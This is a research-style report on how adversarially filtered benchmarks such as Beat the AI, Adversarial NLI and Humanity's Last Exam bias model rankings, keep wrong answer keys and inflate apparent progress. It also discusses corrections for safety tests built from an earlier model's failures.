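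These five models date from 2019 and 2020, so the results don't show that current models have the same weaknesses. A few questions could become harder for models with more knowledge. One context in round 2 describes the 2004 film *Toolbox Murders* as a remake of a 1978 film with the same name. The hypothesis is that *Toolbox Murders* is "both 41 years old and 15 years old", and the answer key lists "entailment". The hypothesis was true in 2019, when the worker wrote it. For a model with access to today's date, "contradiction" would be a reasonable answer, but it would count as wrong.

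## Effects on model rankings and answer keys

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to compare models, so it matters whether the choice of adversary changes the ranking. The only sign of this in *Beat the AI* was that BERT, after training on all the data, beat RoBERTa on the questions collected against RoBERTa but lost to it on the other two adversarial sets. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using each of 18 models as the adversary. They filtered existing questions to avoid paying people to write new ones for each model.

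### How AFLite filters a test set

Their method, AFLite, is an adversarial filtering algorithm that other researchers had designed to remove easy examples from a dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. Phang and colleagues adapted it to filter only the questions used for evaluation. They applied it to the validation sets of MNLI and SNLI, the two inference datasets, and of Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which ask multiple-choice questions that require common sense. On MNLI, it works as follows:

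1. Fine-tune the adversary model on 10% of the training data. Use it to convert every training and validation question into a list of numbers, called its representation.
2. Draw 50,000 training questions at random and train a weak classifier to predict their labels from the representations. Do this 64 times with different random draws.
3. For each validation question, calculate the share of the 64 classifiers that give the correct label. Do the same for each training question, counting only the classifiers that did not train on it.
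4. Remove every validation question with a share of 75% or more. Remove training questions by the same rule, but no more than 10,000 at a time, starting with the most predictable.
5. Return to step 2 with the remaining training questions. Stop when a round removes fewer than 10,000 of them, or when the training set has shrunk to a chosen size.

The classifiers never train on the validation questions, so those questions can't influence the filter that removes them. For most adversaries, the first round removed more than half of these questions.

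Here, AFLite keeps a question if fewer than 48 of the 64 classifiers got it right. This rule is less strict than the one in Beat the AI, so it doesn't force the adversary's score to zero. Phang and colleagues then fine-tuned all 18 models separately on the full training data and tested them on each filtered set. They averaged the results over three fine-tuning runs and three filtering runs.

### Lower scores in a different order

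Stronger adversaries produced harder test sets for almost every model. On the full MNLI validation set, 16 of the 18 models scored between 81% and 91%. None scored above 45% on the set filtered with the strongest adversary, a large version of the DeBERTa model. Scores on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA fell less, and most models stayed far above chance. A few of the weakest models did slightly better as the adversary got stronger, perhaps because different questions are easy for weak and strong models.

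The models' ranking changed with the adversary. Better models still tended to rank higher on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, but on MNLI and SNLI, filtering with a strong adversary scrambled the order much more.

Filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, but Phang and colleagues also suggested a less worrying interpretation, that scores close to chance are mostly noise. The strongest adversaries left all 18 models between about 35% and 45% on the two inference datasets, so neighboring models were on average only 0.6 points apart. If 1,000 questions remained, that gap would be six questions, while the standard error of a single score would be √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1000), about 1.5 percentage points or 15 questions. Some of the ranking was already uncertain before filtering, since the top four models scored between 90.2% and 90.8% on the unfiltered MNLI questions.

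Later evidence supports the noise explanation. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) compared the rankings of 75 models on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on the MMLU questions that survive in MMLU-Pro. The makers of MMLU-Pro had removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly, then reviewed the rest. Of 2,775 pairs of models, 261 changed order between the full set and the surviving questions, compared with 16 to 39 for random subsets of the same size.

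Nearly all of the excess came from models that scored close to chance. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the surviving questions, where guessing would score 25%, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, compared with 1 to 8 for random subsets. A filtered benchmark can still rank models reasonably well if they score clearly above chance, though Li chose the 30% cutoff after seeing the results.

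### The penalty for the adversary and its relatives

When Phang and colleagues tested each model on questions filtered with the same pretrained model, almost every model ranked lower than it did on the unfiltered set, usually by several places, and none ranked higher. Random noise doesn't explain this, because it would have moved models in the middle of the ranking up about as often as down.

The filtering model and the tested model were fine-tuned separately, and the filtering model saw only a small part of the training data. They were related in much the same way as the original BERT and its retrained copies in Beat the AI. A retrained copy therefore no longer scores zero automatically, but it still has a disadvantage that unrelated models don't have.

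Li proved that when a panel of models filters a benchmark, a member's own vote can never raise its score. Suppose the panel keeps questions that fewer than half of its members solve. Replacing one member with an outside model changes whether a question is kept only if the other members' votes don't decide the outcome and the two models disagree. Among those questions, the original member's vote keeps the ones it fails and removes the ones it solves, and neither effect can raise its score.

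The penalty is smaller in larger panels. Li simulated panels on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, using stored results from many models. A member of an eight-model panel lost 4.07 percentage points by voting, while a member of a 96-model panel lost 0.39. On MMLU, the loss was 6.48 points with eight models and 1.03 with 64.

These figures come from scoring the same answers that the models had voted with. Li also scored the models' answers to a second version of each prompt, which wasn't used in the filtering. With eight models, the loss was then 1.24 points instead of 4.05. About two thirds of the loss was therefore tied to one particular set of answers, and about a third carried over to new answers from the same model. Retraining separates bad luck from lasting weakness in a similar way, but it changes the model's weights rather than the prompt.

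Other models from the same family as a panel member also score slightly lower. When four of the panel's eight models came from one family, other models in that family scored 0.66 points lower, relative to unaffected models, than when only one did. MMLU-Pro is a real example, since four of its eight filtering models came from the Llama-2 family. Li added 79 descendants of the filtering models to the comparison and found 36 pairs of models whose order had clearly reversed. In all 36, the model that fell behind was a Llama-2 descendant. The later review also removed questions, so the panel may not fully explain these reversals.

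### The same test on questions written by people

Phang and colleagues also tested their models on Adversarial NLI and on AdversarialQA, as the Beat the AI datasets are often called. The results were similar but less conclusive. On rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, most models scored close to chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance, as it had in the original study. On AdversarialQA, all the models again scored lower when the adversary was stronger, and almost all scored above 20 F1.

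Only two of the 18 models, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large, served as adversaries for these datasets, and neither is among the strongest. Phang and colleagues therefore drew no firm conclusion about live collection. They also noted that most of their models shared one basic design and that they hadn't examined what the difficult questions were about. In a one-page workshop abstract, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) added a third method, TextFooler, which alters the wording of existing examples, and reported the same pattern of harder tests and unstable rankings.

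They suggested that filtering with several different models might reduce the penalty for any one of them. But with every adversary they tried, filtering kept the questions whose answer keys people agreed on least, and using several models would not solve that problem.

### Why filtering collects wrong answer keys

If the answer key is wrong on a question, a model that gives the right answer counts as having failed, and the question enters the benchmark as a hard one. Stronger adversaries raise the share of faulty questions, because they remove more of the sound ones and hardly any of the faulty ones.

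Suppose people submit 10,000 questions and 3% have a wrong answer key. The adversary correctly answers 90% of the 9,700 questions with correct keys, so it misses 970. Of the 300 questions with wrong keys, it matches the key on 5% and is marked wrong on the other 285. The benchmark keeps the 1,255 questions marked wrong, and 285 of them, or 23%, have a wrong key. A reader who answered every question correctly would score 77%.

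In general, let w be the share of submissions with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on sound questions, and m the probability that it matches a wrong key. The share of retained questions with a wrong key is

w(1 − m) / [w(1 − m) + (1 − w)(1 − a)].

| Adversary's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions retained | Wrong keys retained | Share of benchmark with a wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
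| 50% | 4,850 | 285 | 6% |
| 90% | 970 | 285 | 23% |
| 95% | 485 | 285 | 37% |
| 99% | 97 | 285 | 75% |

A retrained copy does no better on questions with wrong answer keys, since its correct answers usually won't match a wrong key either. If a copy correctly answered a quarter of the 970 sound questions and again matched 5% of the wrong keys, removing the questions it was marked correct on would raise the share of wrong keys from 23% to 27%. If the builders keep only questions that several copies fail, each remaining question is less likely to be there because the model failed it by chance, but more likely to have a wrong key.

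Human checking instead lowers the share of questions with wrong keys. A check that removed four in five of those questions and no sound ones would reduce the 23% to about 6%. The benchmarks in this report differ greatly in how carefully people checked them.

### Signs of this in Beat the AI and MNLI

As the adversary got stronger in Beat the AI, the share of questions that other people could answer fell from 87.95% to 85.41% and then 82.63%. Annotators seem to have written unanswerable questions at a nearly constant rate, but these made up a growing share of the dataset because the stronger models answered more of the other questions correctly. In the figures Bartolo and colleagues published, 59.4% of attempts against BiDAF succeeded and 12.05% of the successes were unanswerable, which is 7.2% of all attempts. The same calculation gives 6.9% for BERT and 7.6% for RoBERTa. Some of these questions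 were probably valid ones that three checkers happened to get wrong, so these rates don't estimate the number of wrong keys.

For MNLI and SNLI, Phang and colleagues could use the original annotators' votes. Five people had labeled each validation question, and a question got an answer key only if at least three of them agreed on the label.

| Adversary used for filtering | Annotator agreement, MNLI | Annotator agreement, SNLI |
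|---|---|---|
| None (all questions) | 88.5% | 88.1% |
| BERT-Base | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| DeBERTa, large version | 73.2% | 73.2% |

The three-vote rule keeps agreement at 60% or higher, so an average of 73.2% means that on at least a third of the retained questions, only three out of five people agreed. On the questions the filter removed in its first round, agreement was about 90% whichever model did the filtering.

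Low agreement doesn't always mean that the key is wrong. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, give the example of whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American English speakers would say no, but some people, including regulators, have argued that a burrito is a sandwich. When annotators split three to two on a question, a model scored against a single key loses the point for giving the minority answer. Phang and colleagues think such questions could still be useful if models had to predict how people's answers would divide.

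### A direct count of wrong labels

In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured the effect on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Other researchers had already relabeled its 50,000 validation images by hand, so Guo could run filters using the original labels and count the labeling errors among the images that remained.

By the newer labels, 11.1% of all the original labels were wrong. Among the images that ResNet-50, a standard network, got wrong, 28% had wrong labels. Filtering for images that 66 networks all got wrong left 1,892, and 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labeled object, which is the kind of image the filter is supposed to find.

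ResNet-50's prediction differed from the label on about a quarter of all the images. The formula above then suggests that it matched more than a third of the wrong labels, far more than the 5% in the example. A wrong label often names something similar to the object in the picture, and a network trained on images labeled in the same way can repeat the mistake. Wrong labels still became a larger share of the remaining images, because the 66 networks together removed correctly labeled images much faster. About a fifth of the wrongly labeled images remained after all 66, compared with fewer than 2% of the others.

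The rate of errors in the answer key varies between published benchmarks. ImageNet-Hard consists of images that one model failed in all 324 of the crops it was shown. Guo found that 32% of the images in the half that comes from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. But ImageNet-A, for which people picked out clear photographs from those a model had failed, had wrong labels on about 10% of a small sample, no more than ImageNet itself. In AdVQA, a set of questions about images that people wrote to fool models, 10.5% of the answers were disputed, compared with 19.2% in the ordinary dataset it builds on. AdVQA's builders had also removed questions that annotators judged invalid. Careful checking after the models have failed therefore seems to reduce errors in the answer key.

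Wrong labels had only a small effect on the ranking of models on ImageNet-Hard. When Guo rescored the ImageNet half with corrected labels, none of the top ten models moved more than two places. The best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, because it gained credit for some answers and lost credit for others that had matched a wrong label.

Rankings may be less reliable when the models make few real mistakes. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found that in four of the older benchmarks it examined, including a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, the share of mislabeled or badly written questions was larger than the error rates reported for leading models. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original GSM8K, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on a corrected version.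 Nobody had filtered GSM8K against these models, but a new benchmark built from their failures on it would have included many faulty questions.

### Whether the questions still test the right ability

Even with correct answer keys, a benchmark built from one model's failures might not measure reading or inference in general. Bowman and Dahl argue that collecting examples that current models get wrong is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Bowman also worked on Phang's study.

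One concern is that these benchmarks leave out parts of the task. If the adversary, the model used to select the questions, is good at some part, questions about that part disappear, although a new model might be bad at it. Beat the AI shows signs of this. Its questions had dates, names or numbers as answers less often than SQuAD's did, which Bartolo and colleagues attribute to the models' skill at matching types of answer. A new model with trouble reading dates would lose fewer points on Beat the AI's questions than on SQuAD's.

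Their second concern is that a model can score well by being "different without being better". In the earlier example, the adversary and its retrained copy each answered 150 of the 300 questions correctly, but the copy scored only 17% on the adversary's failures. A third model that also answers 150 correctly, with successes unrelated to the adversary's, would score 50% on those failures. Bowman and Dahl point out that a developer could exploit this by avoiding the data used to pretrain the adversary, so that the new model makes different mistakes.

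Bowman and Dahl (2021) would rather improve ordinary test sets, with broader coverage, several annotators per question and many more questions. Detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80% to 81%, and they estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost more than $1 million. They see a place for contests in which people attack several systems and researchers compare how hard each one is to fool. In a talk based on the paper, Bowman (2021) also called live collection a promising way to find problems in a model's behavior.

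Kiela and colleagues, who built Dynabench, care much less about a model's average performance than about its worst, because the worst case matters most when people rely on a system for something critical. An ordinary test set may contain very few of the failures that a determined person could find in an afternoon. They also didn't intend any one dataset to be permanent. In each round, annotators look for examples that the best current models get wrong, and the next round starts with improved models.

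"Dynabench: Rethinking Benchmarking in NLP" accepts much of the criticism of adversarial data collection. It calls unnatural questions "a real risk" and says that nobody can account for models that don't exist yet. It proposes collecting questions against several model architectures and testing models on every round as well as on good ordinary test sets. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI, but the paper expects adversarial datasets to stay useful for longer.

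Testing on ordinary questions as well addresses the first concern effectively, because it covers the skills that the adversarial set leaves out. The second is harder to address, since researchers keep using each round as a fixed benchmark after it is finished. Nie and colleagues intended Adversarial NLI to measure progress "even for as yet undiscovered models", yet they selected its questions using only BERT and RoBERTa. Kiela and colleagues thought that dependence on the adversary was not yet a big problem, because scores on Adversarial NLI did not differ dramatically across models. The results from Phang and colleagues suggest that it was already a problem for models closely related to the adversary. For other models, their results partly support Kiela and colleagues' view, since questions selected with a strong adversary were harder for nearly every model.

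There is also evidence that questions collected against stronger models differ more from the original task. Bartolo and colleagues trained BERT separately on four sets of 10,000 questions and tested it on SQuAD each time. It scored 82.7 F1 after training on SQuAD questions, 80.6 after training on questions collected against BiDAF, 75.7 on those collected against BERT and 71.7 on those collected against RoBERTa. The drop disappeared when they added the adversarial questions to the full SQuAD training set, so models can learn both kinds, but a score on one kind becomes a poorer guide to the other as the model used to collect the questions improves.

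### Separating difficulty from everything else

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, worked out when a score on an adversarial benchmark can still reveal how a model would do on the original task. They group questions by difficulty, which they measure as the average error of many earlier models. If p(h) is the share of questions at difficulty h and R(h) is a model's accuracy on them, its overall score is

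Σ p(h) R(h).

Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones. It scores 80% on a test that is four fifths easy and 50% on one that is four fifths hard. Anyone who knows the two accuracies can convert one score into the other, but only if both tests use the same kind of hard questions, as they would if the builders had drawn them at random from the original hard questions.

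Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tried this on three sets of small images. In one version, half of the images were a random sample and half were the hardest of the rest. A network trained on a set built this way from CIFAR-10 scored 69.1% on test images from the same set. They used its accuracy at each level of difficulty to estimate that it would score 76.4% on the original distribution, and it scored 76.7%. The estimates were less accurate when they also changed the balance between categories. For one network on a set of clothing images, they estimated 78.8% and measured 75.0%.

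AFLite only partly meets the condition. The questions it keeps are real MNLI questions, but it removes nearly all the easy ones, so few or none are left for estimating a model's accuracy on them. Among equally difficult questions, it also keeps more of those that are hard for one particular adversary.

Live collection doesn't meet the condition because annotators write new questions to exploit a model's weaknesses, so reweighting by difficulty can't turn a score on Beat the AI into a score on SQuAD. Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend publishing a model's accuracy at each level of difficulty instead of a single average. The models used to measure difficulty should predate the adversarial version of the benchmark. Otherwise, the benchmark could influence the difficulty ratings used to correct its scores.

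## Questions filtered against large language models

Anyone can download BERT, fine-tune it with a new seed and see which of the first copy's failures it repeats, but nobody outside OpenAI can do this with GPT-4o because the company has not released the weights or training data. When a benchmark's questions are filtered against a commercial model, outsiders have two substitutes for a retrained copy. They can put the questions to the same model again, which shows how much its answers vary by chance but not how much the results of training do. Or they can test the model's successor, which comes from a different training run but usually also from different data and methods, so a higher score combines the effects of chance and real improvement.

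### The filter behind Humanity's Last Exam

The best-documented case is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of expert questions collected for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, and nearly 1,000 specialists contributed. About 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the rest need a short, exact answer. Roughly one in seven of all the questions includes an image.

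1. A contributor enters a question and its answer, and a program puts the question to several language models. Questions with an image go to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Text-only questions also go to o1-mini and o1-preview.
2. A short-answer question goes forward only if every model gets it wrong. A multiple-choice question can go forward if one model gets it right, since that model may have guessed.
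3. Reviewers with graduate degrees read the question, rate it and suggest changes.
4. In a second round, organizers and reviewers choose the questions for the final set.

The organizers logged more than 70,000 attempts at the first step. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which went to reviewers, and the published exam has 2,500. Before submitting a question, contributors learned whether the models had failed it, so they could rework it and try again, much as the annotators did in *Beat the AI*. The exam therefore combines live collection with filtering.

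### Scores just above zero

On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The scores are above zero because Phan and colleagues put the questions to the models again instead of counting the answers from the filtering stage. They attribute the difference to noise in the models' answers, including lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. They chose to leave in the questions the models now got right rather than filter again.

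Guessing alone could account for the three lowest scores. If six models each pick at random among five options, and a question is kept only when at most one of them is right, each model has a 10% chance of having answered a kept question correctly. When tested again, a model would score 10% on the multiple-choice questions if it repeated its answers, or 20% if it made new random guesses. Multiple choice makes up 24% of the exam, so a model that failed every short-answer question would score between 2.4% and 4.8% overall.

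GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored inside that range, so guessing alone could explain their scores. They may still have answered some short-answer questions correctly, and real models don't guess evenly. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. A successor that scored 5% would have nearly doubled GPT-4o's score, but the whole gain might come from guessing.

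o1's score is too high for this explanation. One possible reason is that contributors tested fewer questions against o1 than against the other models, because OpenAI didn't release the full version until December 2024 and contributors had been submitting questions since September.

### Filter models compared with outsiders

If the filter put its own models at a disadvantage, they should score lower than similar models that were not used in it. The difference seems small. Grok 2, an xAI model about as capable as GPT-4o, was not used in the filter and scored 3.0%, only 0.3 points more than GPT-4o.

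Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), a leaderboard that leaves out the questions with images, shows a slightly larger gap. Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which was not used to filter the questions, scored 5.53% (±0.92), while o1-mini, which was, scored 4.05% (±0.79). One would expect o1-mini to score higher, because it was much better at mathematics, the exam's largest subject. However, Claude 3 Opus, which was also not used as a filter, scored only 3.97%. All three scores are close to what guessing would produce, so the order may depend mainly on how each model guesses.

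DeepSeek-R1, which was not used in the filter and was o1's closest rival at the time, scored 8.57% on the same leaderboard, compared with o1's 8.0% on the full exam. Judging from these comparisons, the filter probably lowered the scores of the models it used by a point or two relative to their peers. The effect looks much weaker here than in Beat the AI, where retraining BERT recovered about 19 points.

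A likely reason is that the exam's filter was stricter, since a text-only question had to get past six models instead of one. Suppose each model has a 30% chance of correctly answering a certain short-answer question, independently of the others. The question gets past all six only 12% of the time. If each model's chance is 10%, that rises to 53%. So the filter removed most of the questions that 2024's models could often answer, and those that remained were also hard for models not used in the filter.

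But a comparison with outside models doesn't measure everything that retraining would. A retrained copy of GPT-4o might answer some questions that the original always gets wrong, though only the companies that train these models could test this. The exam may also have selected against knowledge that all the models of that year shared.

### Asking the same model again

A filter that takes one answer from each model treats every wrong answer as a sign that the model can't solve the question. How often that is a mistake depends on how consistent the model's answers are.

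In *FUSE*, Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 answers per question from Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Because they were comparing methods for picking the best of several answers, they left out every question on which all 50 were wrong. On the remaining questions, a randomly chosen answer was right 52.1% of the time. Filtering with one answer from this model would therefore have marked about 48% of those questions as too hard, although the model had solved each of them at least once.

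Some of those successes may be lucky guesses. A model that picks at random among five options is almost certain to be right at least once in 50 tries, so one success in 50 is poor evidence that a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question. It is better evidence when the answer is a long formula.

The 52.1% also can't be compared with the model's score on the whole exam, because Lee and colleagues removed the questions the model never solved, which raises its average. Phan and colleagues had done the opposite, removing questions that a model solved on one attempt, which lowers that model's average.

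Small changes in wording have a similar effect. When Kelly and colleagues tested models on groups of four similar prompts, the least consistent model answered at least one prompt correctly in nearly every group, but all four in only 18.6% of the groups. A benchmark built from that model's failures would contain many prompts similar to ones it had answered correctly.

Asking GPT-4o the questions again is also less informative at temperature zero, which Phan and colleagues used where the provider allowed it. If the questions were filtered at the same setting, GPT-4o would mostly repeat its earlier answers, and its score would stay low even on questions where the right answer had been almost as probable as the one it gave. A better test would sample several answers to each question at the temperature people normally use and report how often they are correct. Even then, a provider can update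 a model without changing its name, so outsiders can't be sure they are testing the version used for filtering.

### How far the successors have come

Later models score far higher. In June, R&D World (2026) published results for several of them, taken from the companies' own documents. The highest score below comes from the software company Vellum, which reproduced Anthropic's results for Claude Fable 5.1. The Gemini 3 figure comes from a check of the exam's answers by Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026). *HLE-Verified* used only the text questions and averaged five answers to each.

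| Company | Filter model | Score | Later model, without tools | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2.7% | GPT-5.5 | 41.4% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 40.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% |

Claude Fable 5.1 reached 65.0% with tools such as web search. Scores also depend slightly on who runs the test. Anthropic reported 57.8% for Claude Fable 5 without tools, while Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* lists it at 55.5%, based on one answer to each of 2,158 text-only questions.

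Selection explains very little of these gains. Correcting for it would mean replacing GPT-4o's 2.7% with the score of a retrained copy. If the models not used in the filtering are a fair guide, that copy would score perhaps 3% to 6%, which would reduce OpenAI's gain of nearly 39 points by at most a few. Many of the questions have been public since early 2025, so some may have been in later models' training data. The organizers kept a private set of questions partly to detect this.

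The filter affects the starting scores much more. The models of 2024 started near zero only because the organizers had removed the questions they could answer, so the rise from about 3% to about 60% does not mean that models went from near ignorance to moderate expertise. More than 80% of the 70,000 logged attempts never reached the reviewers, presumably in most cases because some model had answered correctly. On all the questions the specialists tried, the 2024 models would have scored much higher, and the improvement since then would look smaller. A commentary from the University of Sydney (2026) also attributed the low first scores to the rejection of questions that models could answer.

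The full exam is already falling out of use as a test of the best models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it among its legacy evaluations and includes a version called HLE-Diamond in its current index.

### Wrong answers in the exam

A stricter filter also raises the share of faulty questions in a benchmark, as the earlier calculation with wrong answer keys showed. Suppose 3% of the attempts to write a question for this exam had a wrong key, nearly all of those passed the filter, and reviewers then accepted sound and faulty questions at the same rate. About 15% of the questions in the finished exam would then have a wrong key.

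#### Chemistry and biology

In July 2025, FutureHouse checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions using outside specialists and the literature-search AI agent it had built. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. For the other 20%, the verdict depended on how one read the question. Ríos attributes the errors to the rule that the exam could include only questions the models got wrong. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* adds that the exam's reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its answer in full. FutureHouse released a smaller set of questions that had passed its own checks.

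The organizers responded by revising their paper and reviewing the answers themselves. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the answer key on 15.4% of the public questions and about 18% of a biology, chemistry and health subset. Part of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's figure comes from how many reviewers must object before a question is flagged. If one is enough, the organizers' own rate for that subset rises to 25%. They argue that several experts are necessary because one reviewer sometimes knew of an old paper that settled a question the others had doubted. They had already run a bug bounty for errors, and they also announced HLE-Rolling, a version they would keep correcting.

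#### All 2,500 questions

In February 2026, Zhai and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba published a check of the whole exam. They approved 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

The figure of nearly three quarters overstates how much of the exam is wrong, because many revisions corrected only the worked solution that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect a model's score. "Uncertain" often meant that the team couldn't determine whether a question was correct. In engineering and the humanities, for example, they rarely found a definite error but could confirm only about a quarter of the questions they hadn't already passed.

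In one computer science question, a language model drafts text and an identical model decides whether to accept each token. The official answer was that the acceptance rate would be slightly below 1, because different calculations on the chip can round differently. The corrected answer is exactly 1, because the question was about the algorithm, not the hardware. Under the official answer, a model that applied the algorithm correctly would have been marked wrong.

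Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the original and corrected versions of the text-only questions. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer the researchers changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
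| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

These figures also show roughly how many questions changed in a way that affects scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on the changed questions and 9.95 on the whole set. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the total. The same calculation gives that figure for four of the five models and 29% for DeepSeek. This is higher than the organizers' 15.4%, though some of the changes may have been small wording fixes that a good reader would not have needed.

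The changed questions were also easier than the rest once they were corrected. Grok 4.1 scored 43.1% on the changed questions and about 24% on the unchanged ones, while DeepSeek scored 47.5% and about 32%. One would expect this if many of the changed questions had originally passed the filter because of an incorrect answer key or a garbled statement rather than real difficulty.

Another possible explanation is how the team looked for errors, which was partly by comparing the answer key with eight attempts by each of several models. This makes it easier to find errors that wrongly lowered models' scores than errors that wrongly raised them, so corrections would tend to raise scores. Specialists made the final decisions, which should limit the effect but may not remove it. The paper also describes tests of eight models but lists only seven in its table, and two of those, Claude Opus 4.5 and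 Qwen3-Max, have identical scores on the original questions, possibly because of a copying error.

The corrections narrowed the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.2 from 7 points to 5 but did not change the order of the five models above, so the errors seem to have distorted the scores more than the ranking. If 15% to 26% of the questions are faulty, a model that answered every question correctly might score only about 75% to 85%. Claude Fable 5.1's 60.9% is therefore closer to the practical maximum than it looks.

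#### Physics

The third check, from September 2026, was a by-product of another experiment. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, needed physics problems with reliable answers to test whether one model can find errors in another's reasoning. They started with 228 physics questions, including some from related fields such as biophysics. They removed questions with images, which left 178, then multiple-choice questions, which left 144, and then questions that tested recall instead of multi-step reasoning, which left 99.

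Of these 99 questions, 16 had an official answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. The team, whose lead author had also contributed to the exam, reported them to the organizers. Because the sample is small, the true error rate for problems of this kind could be between about 10% and 25%, which is consistent with the organizers' estimate for the whole exam.

That count omits some kinds of fault. The team set aside nine of the 99 questions for a pilot study and later dropped another 11, some because they were inconsistent and others because they had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one dropped question, about the fatigue life of a material, depended on an assumed maximum number of stress cycles. The key used ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a model that used one million would be marked wrong even if its physics was correct.

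Three leading models of 2026 gave the right final answer 65% of the time on the 79 remaining questions, with the answer keys corrected where necessary. Their predecessors had failed all of these questions during filtering.

### Safety tests built from a predecessor's failures

A developer could build a safety test in a similar way, by collecting conversations in which its current model replied badly and testing the next model on them. This is a reasonable way to check whether known problems persist, but a poor way to measure how much safer the new model is, because the developer selected only conversations in which the old model did badly.

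Suppose a model handles 100,000 conversations. In 1,000 difficult ones, it has an even chance of replying badly. In the other 99,000, it replies badly once in every 200. It therefore gives about 500 bad replies in the difficult conversations and about 495 in the ordinary ones, and the developer turns all 995 conversations into a test. If the same model replies to them again, it does well in about 250 of the 500 difficult conversations and in almost all of the ordinary ones, so it scores about 75% on a test made of its own failures.

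If the new model scores 90%, it has improved by 15 points on these conversations. Comparing it with the old model's recorded replies, all of them bad, would show an improvement of 90 points, and the same comparison would show an improvement of 75 points for an unchanged model.

Grading errors can exaggerate the gain further. Developers often use another language model to judge whether a reply is acceptable. If the judge sometimes rejects good replies at random, those conversations enter the test as failures, and the judge will probably accept the next good reply. But if the judge rejects the same kind of good reply every time, the error lowers every model's score.

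The simplest correction is to run the old model again on the finished test, several times per conversation, with the same settings and judge as for the new model. The old model's first replies determine which conversations go into the test, and only its later replies count toward its score. In the example, this reduces the apparent gain from 90 points to 15.

That removes the luck in sampling and grading but not in training. The old model may have weaknesses that another training run on the same data would not have produced, and a test built from its failures will include many of them. To estimate this effect, the developer would have to retrain the old model, or at least repeat the last stage of its training, and score the copy on the same conversations. A company can do this with its own models, but outsiders who study them can't.

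Neither correction shows what the new model does worse, because the test leaves out conversations that the old model handled well. To find out, the developer could collect the new model's failures and test the old model on them, or score both models on a random sample of conversations that isn't filtered by either model's replies.

The random sample is the fairest comparison, but it may need to be very large. If 1% of replies are bad, an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.8% requires about 35,000 conversations per model. A test built from failures needs far fewer, because bad replies are much more common in it. For the same reason, its failure rate does not directly measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. The old model in the example gives a bad reply in 25% of the test conversations when rerun on them, but in only 1% of all conversations.

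These corrections apply only if the developer chose the cases by a model's failures, and a test can be difficult or surprising without being built that way. Kelly and colleagues selected their starting prompts partly because a leading model's failure on them would be surprising. That criterion doesn't by itself put any particular model at a disadvantage. Readers can interpret a successor's score only if they know which model, if any, was used to select the cases, how many attempts it had at each one, and whether anyone ran it again afterward.

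## Ways to depend less on one model

### Several copies of the adversary

Rerunning the old model corrects a successor's score after the benchmark is built. Builders can also depend less on one model while they collect the questions, for example by training the adversary model several times with different seeds.

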